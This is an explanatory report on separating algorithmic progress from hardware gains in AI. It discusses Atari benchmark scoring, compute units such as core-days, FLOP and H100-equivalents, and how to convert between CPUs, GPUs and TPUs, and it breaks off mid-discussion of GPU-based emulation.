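# Measuring AI progress per unit of compute: comparing results across hardware and separating algorithms from computing power

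## What a score-per-compute graph measures

A score-per-compute graph plots how well AI systems do a task against the compute they used. In this report, compute means the amount of calculation used to train a system, unless otherwise noted. Researchers use these graphs to work out how much of the progress in AI comes from better methods and how much from more computing power.

Score-per-compute graphs are useful because a new program often beats an old one while running on more hardware, or on a different kind, so the score alone does not show whether the method improved. For example, Constantin (2017), in *performance trends in ai*, noted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played notably better than earlier programs such as Crazy Stone and Pachi, but also used much more hardware and data. The results do not show how strong the older programs would have been with AlphaGo's resources. Brundage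 (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, treated an algorithm on an average consumer's computer and the same algorithm on the world's largest cluster as two different results, and therefore preferred to speak of "states of the art", in the plural, each with its resources stated.

### Reinforcement learning and the Atari benchmark

Much of the early work on such graphs used agents that learn to play video games by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and chooses an action. The environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "policy" for the rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over the long run. In most current agents the policy is a neural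 network, and training changes its numerical weights. These agents usually produce their own training data by playing, whereas an image classifier can learn from a fixed set of labelled pictures. Training an agent therefore uses compute to run a copy of the game as well as the network.

These agents are usually tested on the Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built on an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. An agent sees a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high and picks one of 18 joystick actions. Its reward is typically the change in the game's score from one frame to the next. Bellemare and colleagues wanted games that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting in their own right, and made by people with no stake in the research. The games also take little computing power to run, and the original emulator produced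 up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times the speed of real play. *The Arcade Learning Environment* reported results on 55 games, and the standard set now has 57.

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which learned from screen images with a neural network, made the Arcade Learning Environment famous. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the 2015 version beat human-level play in 29 of 49 games. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) still ranks the environment as the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tests an agent on ten of its games where progress has been slow.

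### Turning game points into one score

Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers rescale them. The human-normalised score puts random play at 0% and a human reference player at 100%:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random play) ÷ (human score − random play)

In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the human reference is 30.5, so an agent that scores 59.3 gets (59.3 − 1.7) ÷ (30.5 − 1.7), or 200%. In Seaquest, random play earns 68.4 points and the human reference is 42,054.7, so an agent that scores 10,000 gets about 24%. The reference values come from the DQN team, which used a professional player for the human scores, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses them.

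The scale is uneven because the room above 100% differs enormously between games. In Skiing, where scores are negative, the human baseline is −4,336.9 and the best possible score is −3,272, or about 108%. In Beam Rider, DeepMind's agent MuZero reached 27,469%. Badia and colleagues also acknowledge that the human baseline may understate what people can do.

That spread is why the mean and the median over games can give such different impressions. Spread over 57 games, the Beam Rider result alone adds about 480 percentage points to MuZero's mean. Badia and colleagues compared MuZero with Agent57 on several summaries:

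| Summary over 57 games | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| Mean with each game capped at 100% | 100% | 89.9% |
| Games above the human reference | 57 | 51 |

MuZero leads on the mean and the median, and Agent57 leads on the other two. The median is the score of the 29th game when all 57 are ranked by score, so one extreme result has little effect on it. But an agent could score zero on the 28 games below it without changing the median. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) notes that researchers can also raise the median by tuning an algorithm for the games near the middle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It resists outliers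 and varies less than the median from one set of runs to the next, but it also doesn't reflect total failure on a few games.

How far readers can trust a point's height on the graph also depends on how each game starts and on chance. Some papers begin each test with a random number of "no-op" moves, up to 30, in which the agent does nothing. Others begin from positions that expert human players reached, which tests something different. Chance matters because training the same algorithm twice gives two different scores. Repeating the training takes a lot of computing time, so most papers report only a handful of runs. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

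### Chips, and four reasons why scores rise

Atari agents have run on three kinds of chip. A central processing unit (CPU) has a modest number of cores, each of which can quickly run a long sequence of varied instructions where each step may depend on the last, as emulating a game console requires. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once, which suits the large matrix multiplications in a neural network. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) gives up even more flexibility for speed at matrix arithmetic.

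A typical Atari run uses CPUs for the game and a GPU or TPU for the network, but this division is not fixed. Delfosse and colleagues rewrote more than 45 of the games so that thousands of copies run in parallel on a single GPU. An agent learning from the screen then completes 100 million steps in under an hour on one Nvidia A100, compared with several hours using the usual CPU emulator. Comparing that run with an older one requires deciding how much CPU time to count as equal to an hour on an A100.

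Scores can rise for four reasons, whatever the chip:

- Researchers find a better algorithm, one that reaches the same score with less calculation.
- Manufacturers sell faster or cheaper chips, so the same money or time buys more calculation.
- A laboratory spends a larger budget, running more chips or running them for longer.
- The agent learns from more data, which in Atari means more frames of play.

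Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) found in *Atari-5* that the number of training frames behind the best Atari results grew more than a thousandfold in the five years between DQN and Agent57. This growth far exceeded the fall in the cost of computing. Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing, or about 41 years of uninterrupted play at the console's normal speed.

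In reinforcement learning, more data nearly always means more compute, because a computer has to simulate each new frame and the network has to process it. But sample efficiency, which is how little experience an agent needs to reach a given score, is different from compute efficiency, which is how little calculation a method needs to reach it. An agent that stores its frames and trains on them repeatedly can be sample-efficient but use a lot of compute. The Atari 100k test, for instance, allows only 100,000 steps (two to three hours of play) on each of 26 games, but does not limit how much calculation the agent spends on them.

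Running a trained system, called inference, also takes compute. A 2020 OpenAI analysis treated training efficiency and inference efficiency separately. In one of its examples, the image classifier ShuffleNet matched the older AlexNet with an 18-fold gain in inference efficiency after five years. A graph of training compute would not show that gain.

The four causes also affect one another. Brundage pointed out that faster hardware lets researchers try more experiments in a given time, so some algorithmic discoveries happen because of better chips. Without software that can spread one training run over many machines, a large budget is of little use. Brundage also saw more progress in an algorithm that plays every game with the same settings than in one that an expert has to adjust for each, because the second requires more human effort. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*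 (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) lists several other resources that a system may draw on, including expert knowledge, software and development time. A graph that counts compute as the only resource leaves all of these out.

### The two axes and how to use them

Compute goes on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical axis. The compute axis is usually logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of compute. Each system is a point, or a curve if its developers published scores at several stages of training.

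Compute can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication, and a chip's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). Another common unit is the core-day, the work one CPU core does in a day. Plotting a GPU or TPU run in core-days requires choosing how many CPU cores the chip counts as. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues counted a GPU as five CPUs.

When the horizontal axis shows FLOP, a larger compute budget moves a system's point to the right and, if the method can use the extra compute, upwards. More frames of play have the same effect. A better algorithm moves the point up at the same compute, or left at the same score. A cheaper chip would move the point left only if the axis showed dollars instead of FLOP.

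The graph shows the score each method reaches with a given amount of compute, read vertically, and the compute each method needs to reach a given score, read horizontally. Suppose an old agent reaches 200% after 1,000 core-days, and a new one finishes at 300% after 4,000. Those two points do not show which method is better. If the new agent had already passed 200% at 500 core-days, it needed half as much compute as the old one, so its compute efficiency at that score is twice as high. If it passed 200% only at 2,000 core-days, it is less efficient at that score, and its higher final score may be due more to its larger compute budget than to its method. Even then, the old agent might have stalled at 220% however long it ran. The comparison can come out differently at different scores, so anyone making it should state which score they used.

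Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed score, due to better methods rather than better chips. It is measured as a ratio, so "half the compute" means the same thing on any benchmark, while a gain of 50 percentage points could be trivial in Beam Rider and impossible in Skiing. Grace (2013) warns more generally in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that progress which slows by one measure always accelerates by some other.

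Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency since a reference date. In the favourable version of the example, the new agent's 4,000 core-days count as 8,000 effective core-days by the old agent's standard, if the twofold gain also holds at that larger scale. The Pareto frontier is the set of systems that no other system beats on both score and compute. A system with a modest score can be on the frontier if it reaches that score with the least compute.

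### Early attempts

Grace's report was an early systematic effort to compare algorithmic gains with hardware gains. It covered fields from chess and Go to factoring and physics simulation, and estimated the contribution of software by subtracting an approximate share for hardware from total progress. The two contributions came out broadly similar. In a 2016 workshop paper, Brundage called for models of AI progress that included hardware as an explicit variable, and about a year later he pointed to a graph of Atari points per CPU-day. In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, began a public collection of AI results to separate hype from real progress and to learn which kinds of AI needed legal, political and safety work first. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), as the collection was called, merged data from Grace, Constantin,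 and Brundage and Jack Clark with results from the research literature. It defined a measurement as a score by a particular project at a particular time, with no mention of compute. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, Brundage among them, took most of their Atari systems from that collection and added compute as an axis. They argued that reporting performance without the resources used misstates progress, because it draws effort towards record scores and away from efficiency and generality. Of the twenty Atari entries they examined, only three came with a full account of the computation and none described the hardware, so they had to estimate much of the compute from the type of method and from comparisons in later papers.

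## Putting CPUs, GPUs and TPUs on one scale

If one Atari agent trains for ten days on a GPU and another for ten days on 16 CPU cores, comparing their compute requires a common unit. Researchers have used CPU cores, arithmetic operations, a reference chip, dollars, energy and hours. The choice matters because the speed ratio between two chips varies by program. Google's first TPU, for example, ran one neural network 71 times as fast as a CPU and another only 1.2 times as fast.

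### CPU cores

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues needed a conversion to compare DeepMind's Go programs, which ran on different mixtures of chips. They used this one:

1 TPUv2 ≃ 3 TPUv1 ≃ 36 GPUs ≃ 180 CPUs

TPUv1 is Google's first-generation TPU, and TPUv2 is its successor. One GPU counts as 5 CPUs, and one TPUv1 counts as 12 GPUs or 60 CPUs. The cited source is *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), a paper by Google's engineers on the first TPU.

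Jouppi and colleagues compared three chips that Google was running in its data centres in 2015: an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU, an Nvidia K80 GPU and the TPU. They timed six of Google's neural networks, which represented 95% of the company's demand for neural-network inference. They did not time training, for which Google bought ordinary GPUs. The first TPU calculates only in integers, and virtually all training at the time used floating-point numbers. Each result is for one die (a single piece of silicon). A K80 card has two dies, so "one GPU" means half a card. "One CPU" means the whole chip with all its cores.

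| Relative speed at inference | GPU ÷ CPU | TPU ÷ CPU | TPU ÷ GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the six networks | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Highest of the six networks | 2.7 | 71 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 1.1 | 14.5 | 13.2 |
| Mean weighted by Google's usage | 1.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 |
| 2018 equivalence | 5 | 60 | 12 |

Only the ratio between the TPU and the GPU is close to the 2018 figure. In the measurements, a GPU equals one or two CPUs on average instead of five, and a TPU equals 15 to 29 CPUs instead of 60. The measurements do not cover the TPUv2, which Google announced a month after the paper came out.

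The 2018 figures may instead come from rated peak speeds. According to the encyclopedia article *Tensor Processing Unit*, a TPUv2 chip peaks at 45 trillion operations per second, and Google mounted the chips in modules of four that peak at 180 trillion. If "1 TPUv2" means a module, the equivalence implies that a GPU peaks at 5 trillion and a CPU at 1 trillion. Those speeds are plausible for the period, as the Haswell peaks at 1.3 trillion. This is a guess, because Martínez-Plumed and colleagues do not explain their calculation. If it is right, "CPU" also means a whole chip here, and applying the ratio to single TPUv2 chips would overstate their compute fourfold.

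In Jouppi and colleagues' measurements, a K80 die did the work of 1.1 to 1.9 Haswell chips, or 20 to 34 cores, and a TPU did the work of about 260 to 530 cores. The difference between a chip and a core matters because the equivalence is easy to misread as "one GPU equals five cores". Counting a GPU as 5 cores and a TPU as 60 understates both by a factor of about four to nine. Counting a GPU as five whole 18-core chips, or 90 cores, overstates it by a factor of about three to five.

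The agent that trained for ten days on one GPU used 50 core-days if a GPU counts as 5 cores, 200 to 340 at the measured ratio, and 900 if a GPU counts as 90 cores. The agent on 16 cores used 160 core-days. Depending only on the conversion ratio, the GPU agent can appear to have used about a third as much compute as the CPU agent or almost six times as much.

Even the measured ratios may not carry over to other work, for several reasons:

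- Google's services needed fast answers, which forced the chips to process small batches. On one network with a limit of about 7 milliseconds, the TPU was 41 times as fast as the CPU. Without the limit it was 21 times as fast. Training has no such deadline.
- The CPU used floating-point arithmetic while the TPU used 8-bit integers. Google's engineers had rewritten one network to use 8-bit integers on the CPU, and it ran about 3.5 times as fast.
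- "A CPU" can be many things. Another benchmark, Fathom, had found GPUs much faster than CPUs at inference. Jouppi and colleagues pointed out that its CPU had only four cores, and that its programs did not use the CPU's special instructions for this kind of arithmetic.
- "A GPU" can be many things too. Google DeepMind (2018) described a first-generation TPU as roughly similar in inference speed to a single Titan V, a newer Nvidia GPU, while warning that the designs are not directly comparable. A TPUv1 was therefore worth about 13 GPUs or about one, depending on the GPU.

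Core-days are a good unit for work that runs on CPUs, such as emulating a game console or running a traditional chess engine. Converting a GPU run into core-days requires the ratio of the two chips' speeds on similar work, ideally measured by timing the same reinforcement-learning program on both.

### Operations

Counting floating-point operations avoids most of these problems, because a given calculation takes the same number of operations on any chip. OpenAI used two methods in 2018 to estimate the training compute of well-known AI systems.

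One method works from the structure of the network. The sizes of the layers determine how many multiply-and-add steps the network needs to process one example, and each step is two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Training on an example therefore takes about three times as many operations as just processing it:

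training FLOP = multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3 × examples × passes through the data

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, needs about 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image. Its developers trained it with 90 passes through 1.2 million images:

0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷, probably because it rounded the inputs for publication.

The other method works from the hardware:

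training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the program achieves. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 GPUs, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. Taking 5.5 days, or 475,200 seconds, and a utilisation of 33%:

2 × 475,200 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Few papers report utilisation, so OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, based on its own experience. It aimed for estimates within a factor of two to three of the true value. Where it could both estimate compute from the hardware and count operations, the results mostly agreed well. The hardware estimate was 9% higher than the count for Seq2Seq, a translation system, and about 40% higher for a large search over network designs.

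These checks are less reassuring for Atari agents. OpenAI's published examples with both estimates are vision, speech and language networks, most of them large enough to keep a GPU busy. An Atari agent often has a small network and may spend much of its time waiting for the emulator. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, gives 20% to 70% as a typical range for utilisation in training, so even in ordinary cases the assumed utilisation can change a result more than threefold. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes 40% for more recent systems.

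OpenAI also counted about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for DQN, roughly 1/200 of AlexNet's total. The network needs about 2.55 million multiply-adds per input, and OpenAI assumed 5 million updates with 32 examples each. A GTX 580 at 33% utilisation could do this much arithmetic in under 80 minutes. But the count covers only the updates, not the network passes that choose the agent's moves during play or the emulator, which takes CPU time but does little floating-point arithmetic.

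Assuming a fixed utilisation can also make an engineering gain look like an algorithmic one. If engineers rewrite a training program so that it keeps the GPU twice as busy, it finishes in half the time but does the same number of operations. Someone who estimates compute from the shorter time, still assuming the usual 33% utilisation, will conclude that the run took half the compute and may credit a better algorithm.

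Regulators face the same choice of methods. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, compared estimates based on hardware with estimates based on a model's parameters. The Commission's guidelines let AI developers either track hardware use or count operations from the model's architecture, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

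FLOP is usually the best unit for comparing algorithms if neural networks account for most of the computation. Counting FLOP from the network's structure is preferable when the paper gives enough detail.

### Precision, memory and chip generation

The hardware method uses a chip's peak speed, but a modern chip has several. Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but take up less space, so a chip can process more of them at once. Recent chips also have dedicated matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, that work best with short numbers. An Nvidia H100, released in 2022, peaks at about 66 trillion operations per second with ordinary 32-bit numbers, 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers in its tensor cores, and 1,980 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Using the 32-bit peak for a 16-bit training run would understate its compute by a factor of 15.

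The speedup from using fewer bits per number also varies between chips. Across the chips that Epoch AI examined in 2023, 8-bit arithmetic in matrix units was on average 13 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, compared with 30 times on the H100. The relative speed of two chips can therefore change with the number format, even if both run at their rated speed.

Memory can matter as much as arithmetic, because a chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies the numbers. This supply rate is called memory bandwidth, and Jouppi and colleagues show how it limited the first TPU. The chip's peak was 92 trillion operations per second, but its memory could supply only 34 billion bytes per second. To run at full speed, a program had to do about 2,700 operations, or 1,350 multiply-adds, with each byte of weights it fetched. One of Google's networks did only 168 multiply-adds per byte,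 which capped it at about 12% of the peak, or 11 trillion operations per second, and it reached 9.7 trillion. AlphaGo's network, which did 2,888 per byte, reached 86 trillion on the same chip.

The Haswell needed only 13 multiply-adds per byte to reach its peak, and the K80 only 9. A network that fetched a lot of data for little arithmetic therefore held the TPU back far more than the other chips, which helps to explain why the TPU's advantage varied so much between networks. In a simulation, giving the TPU the K80's type of memory made it 2.6 to 3.9 times as fast on average without changing its peak speed, excluding time spent communicating with the host computer. Similarly, *Benchmarking TPU, GPU, and CPU Platforms for Deep Learning* (2019) found that the third-generation TPU was up to 3 times as fast as the second, although its peak was only 2.3 times as high, because it also had more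 memory and higher bandwidth.

On Nvidia's GPUs, arithmetic has improved much faster than memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined 102 data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Peak 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and peak 32-bit speed every 1.67 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. Over ten years, this amounts to about 130 times the 16-bit speed but only eight times the bandwidth. A program limited by how fast it can fetch data might therefore run little more than eight times faster, even though a large matrix multiplication might gain most of the 130-fold improvement.

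"One GPU" is a poor unit for comparing results several years apart. AlexNet's training took 11 GPU-days on two GTX 580s. An H100 running at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers could do the same number of operations in about 20 minutes. A network as small as AlexNet might not reach 40%, but the number of GPU-days would still fall by a factor of hundreds with no change in the algorithm. Counting every GPU as five CPUs would make that fall look like a gain in compute efficiency.

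### H100-equivalents

Since most large training runs now use GPUs, TPUs or similar chips, analysts often use a particular GPU as the reference instead of a CPU core. The usual choice is the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips like this:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak)

The peaks are for "dense" calculations, so they leave out the extra speed some chips gain when many of the numbers are zero. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit peak because it understands that major labs now use 8-bit numbers widely, for training as well as inference. A seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100, according to You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*.

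The H100-equivalent is useful for adding up very different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* listed one data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million.

There is more than one definition, however. Dean converts chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. The H100 scores about 15,800. If halving the number of bits exactly doubles the speed, TPP is the same in every format, and the two definitions agree. This is usually close to the truth, but Del Sozzo and colleagues point to an exception. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, peaks at 4,500 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion with 4-bit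 numbers, about 3.1 times as many. This gives three exchange rates for the same chip:

- By peak 8-bit speed, a B300 equals 2.3 H100s.
- By TPP, calculated from its 4-bit speed, it equals 3.5 H100s.
- For a program that can use 4-bit numbers, it equals about 7 H100s, because the H100 has no native 4-bit arithmetic and has to run the program at its 8-bit speed.

Even the specifications are uncertain for some chips. Published 16-bit speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. You et al. could not find an 8-bit speed for its successor, the 910C, so they assumed it was about double the chip's 16-bit speed.

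Chips with equal specifications don't always do equal work. By Epoch AI's definition, a seventh-generation TPU, which Google calls Ironwood, and a B300 are both worth about 2.3 H100s. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, tested both at running language models in 2026, and the TPU had lower throughput across much of the range. At 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per second per user, the TPU was still cheaper, at $0.181 per million tokens against $0.276 for the B300, because it costs less per hour. For inference, Dean sometimes converts chips by memory bandwidth instead of TPP.

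H100-equivalents measure how fast a set of chips can calculate. Multiplying that speed by running time and utilisation gives the total calculation done in a training run, which is the quantity to plot on a compute axis. One H100-equivalent running for a day at 40% utilisation does about 7 × 10¹⁹ 8-bit operations.

### Money, energy and time

Dollars are the right unit for someone who wants to know what a given budget can achieve, although cheaper chips then look like better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance,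 or about 37 times as much per dollar.

Prices also include profit margins, which differ greatly between sellers. These are Epoch AI's figures for several chips around the end of 2025:

| Chip | Seller or designer | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1.00 |
| GB300 | Nvidia | 2.33 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.38 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 5.88 |

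Google's and Amazon's chips look so much better partly because Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, while the Nvidia prices include Nvidia's margin. For earlier TPUs, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that each chip cost Google about $5,000, while a GPU with equivalent performance would have sold for about $10,000 to $12,000. Using a market price instead of Google's own cost therefore roughly doubles the estimated cost of a training run on TPUs.

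The price of using an AI system reflects even more factors. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. Better algorithms, better hardware and economic forces such as competition between sellers all contributed to this fall.

Energy comparisons are useful to anyone paying for electricity or estimating emissions, and they leave out profit margins. Jouppi and colleagues reported performance per watt partly because they could not publish what Google paid for its chips. The result depends on which equipment is counted. The TPU server had 17 to 34 times the performance per watt of the CPU server when the host computer's power was included, and 41 to 83 times when it was excluded. For a whole facility, Epoch AI puts total power at roughly twice the rated power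 of the AI chips.

Chips also use energy when idle. Running AlphaGo's network at 10% load, the first TPU drew 88% of the power it used at full load, compared with 66% for the K80 and 56% for the Haswell. An agent that leaves its GPU idle while the emulator runs will therefore look worse when measured by energy than by operations.

Comparing CPUs and GPUs by price gives a different ratio from comparing them by power. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the B300 GPU with two leading CPUs from Intel and AMD. The GPU costs almost five times as much as either CPU and draws 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power. Neither ratio measures how much faster the GPU would train an Atari agent.

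Wall-clock time, the time a run takes from start to finish, is the easiest measure to record and matters to researchers waiting for results. It suits comparisons on identical hardware. DAWNBench, a 2017 competition that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cite, timed how long systems took to train to a set accuracy. When the hardware differs, wall-clock time combines the effect of the algorithm with the effects of the number of chips, their speed and how well the software divides the work. Ten GPUs running for one day use as many GPU-days as one GPU running for ten days, but they finish in a tenth of the time.

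A count of inferences can't replace a unit of compute either. The first TPU handled 360,000 inferences per second with a small four-layer network but 4,700 with an 89-layer one.

### Choosing a unit

| Unit | What it holds fixed | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| CPU core-days | The work of one reference core | Differences between CPU models; the exchange rate for GPUs and TPUs, which changes with the program |
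| FLOP, counted from the network | The arithmetic the network needs, on any chip | Emulation and other work outside the network; number precision; time spent waiting for memory |
| FLOP, estimated from chip time | Rated peak speed and an assumed utilisation | Actual utilisation, so better engineering can look like a better algorithm |
| H100-equivalent days | Rated speed in one number format | Memory bandwidth, software quality and utilisation |
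| Dollars | The buyer's budget | Falling chip prices, sellers' margins and whether the buyer rents or owns the chips |
| Energy | Electricity used | Improving chip efficiency, idle power and whether host computers and cooling count |
| Wall-clock time | How long the researcher waits | The number and speed of the chips |

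## Costing a run that uses both CPUs and GPUs

An agent learning an Atari game usually occupies several CPU cores and a GPU for its whole run, so its cost in core-days is a sum:

core-days = days × (cores + r × GPUs)

Here r is the exchange rate, the number of CPU cores that one GPU counts as. Its value determines most of the total for a run on one GPU and a few cores, but hardly changes the total for a run on one GPU and hundreds of cores. No single value of r is correct for reinforcement learning, because a GPU's useful output depends on how quickly the cores supply it with frames and how much calculation the network needs per frame.

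### The training loop

Dalton and Frosio, in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through GPU Atari Emulation*, describe the usual arrangement, which repeats three steps:

1. CPU cores run many copies of the game. Each copy carries out its latest action and returns a new frame and a reward.
2. The frames go to the GPU, where the network picks the next action for each copy. The actions go back to the CPU.
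3. Every few steps, the GPU uses the stored frames to update the network's weights.

Large systems split these jobs between separate programs. *Acceleration for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Parallel and Distributed Computing* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls the programs that play the game "actors" and those that compute the updates "learners". Some systems also have a replay memory that stores old experience and a server that holds the current weights.

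The slowest step limits the speed of the run, because the CPU cores can't advance the games until they receive actions, and the network can't choose actions until it receives frames. Stooke and Abbeel (2018), in *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the games and the network take equal time, the cores and the GPU are each idle half the time. They divided the games into two groups so that the GPU could choose actions for one group while the cores advanced the other.

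How long the GPU sits idle also depends on the algorithm. DQN trains repeatedly on old frames, so the GPU can keep working while new ones arrive. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which DeepMind published in 2016, learns only from new experience, so a straightforward GPU implementation leaves the GPU idle most of the time.

The time a run spends on the game limits how much a GPU can speed it up. Suppose a run on CPU cores alone spends a quarter of its time on the game and three-quarters on the network. A GPU that does the network's work 20 times as fast cuts the run to 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ 20 = 0.29 of its former length, a 3.5-fold speedup. Even an infinitely fast GPU would give only a 4-fold speedup. If a much larger network took up 98% of the time, the same GPU would give a speedup of about 14-fold.

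In Dalton and Frosio's tests, a common algorithm playing 256 copies of Pong on the CPU kept the GPU busy only 2% to 15% of the time. OpenAI usually assumes that a GPU averages 33% of its peak speed. That would overstate such a run's compute at least twofold, since a GPU that is busy 15% of the time can't average more than 15% of its peak.

Waiting is still common in newer work. *EBRL* (2026) reports that GPUs training a robot controller were idle 47% of the time, even with software designed to overlap the steps. For language models trained by reinforcement learning, *TIDE* (2026) reports that 17% to 40% of GPU-hours were lost to idle and inefficient GPUs. When such a model learns to use tools, the tools can be the bottleneck. In *RollArt* (2025), resetting the environments took 78% of the time spent gathering experience when some of them timed out.

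### Measuring an exchange rate

The direct way to find r is to run one algorithm with and without a GPU. Babaeizadeh, Frosio and colleagues did this for A3C in *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (2016). In the original algorithm, 16 agents play on 16 CPU cores, and each agent has its own copy of the network. In their GPU version, GA3C, the agents only play and queue their frames, which a single network on the GPU processes in batches.

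If a machine has c cores and adding a GPU makes it s times as fast, the GPU has added the work of c × (s − 1) cores. Applying this to two of their machines, each with 16 cores, gives very different rates:

| GPU | Network | Actions per second, CPU only | Actions per second, with GPU | Speedup | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan X | Standard | 352 | 1,361 | 3.9 | 46 |
| Titan X | Largest | 11 | 490 | 45 | about 700 |
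| Tesla K80 | Standard | 300 | 1,248 | 4.2 | 51 |
| Tesla K80 | Largest | 38 | 256 | 6.7 | 92 |

The same Titan X is equivalent to 46 CPU cores with the standard A3C network and about 700 with the largest one. Both figures are far above a rate of 5 cores per GPU, and both depend on the software. An agent on the Titan X machine waited 108 milliseconds on average for its next action, but the GPU's calculation took only a tenth of that. Assembling the batch and calling the prediction function in Python took the rest, and Babaeizadeh and colleagues thought a faster programming language might reduce that time.

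Published training times offer a rough check on the rate of 46. A3C took four days on 16 cores, or 64 core-days. GA3C reached similar scores on several games after one day on hardware that Dalton and Frosio list as 16 cores and one GPU. Counting the GPU as 46 cores (r = 46) gives a total of 62 core-days, almost the same as A3C, which is what we should expect from two versions of one algorithm. At r = 5 the total is 21 core-days, and GA3C would appear to be three times as efficient.

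The check is rough because the scores differ a lot by game. In Pong, GA3C scored 18 and A3C scored 6, but in Up'n Down, GA3C scored 8,623 and A3C scored 74,706. GA3C also isn't quite the same algorithm. Its frames wait in a queue, and the network changes between choosing an action and training on the result, which can make learning less stable. Babaeizadeh and colleagues considered it impossible to compare speed directly with the published A3C, because they had neither its code nor its average number of frames or updates per second.

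### Moving the game onto the GPU

Dalton and Frosio, both at Nvidia, removed the CPU from most of the loop by writing CuLE, which runs the Atari emulator on the GPU with one thread per copy of the game. With 4,096 copies and random moves, a Titan V produced a median of 64,000 frames per second across the Atari games. The usual emulator peaked at 18,000 on the machine's CPU, so for this job the GPU matched about 3.6 of those CPUs.

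The ratio varied with the game and the number of copies. CuLE ran Riverraid at 155,000 frames per second but Up'n Down at 41,000. Copies of a game in different states need different instructions, which slows a GPU down. The CPU was faster with 128 copies or fewer.

Frames per second measure only the supply of experience, so Dalton and Frosio also timed how long an agent took to reach an average score of 18 in Pong, where 21 is the maximum. The network ran on a GPU in every case:

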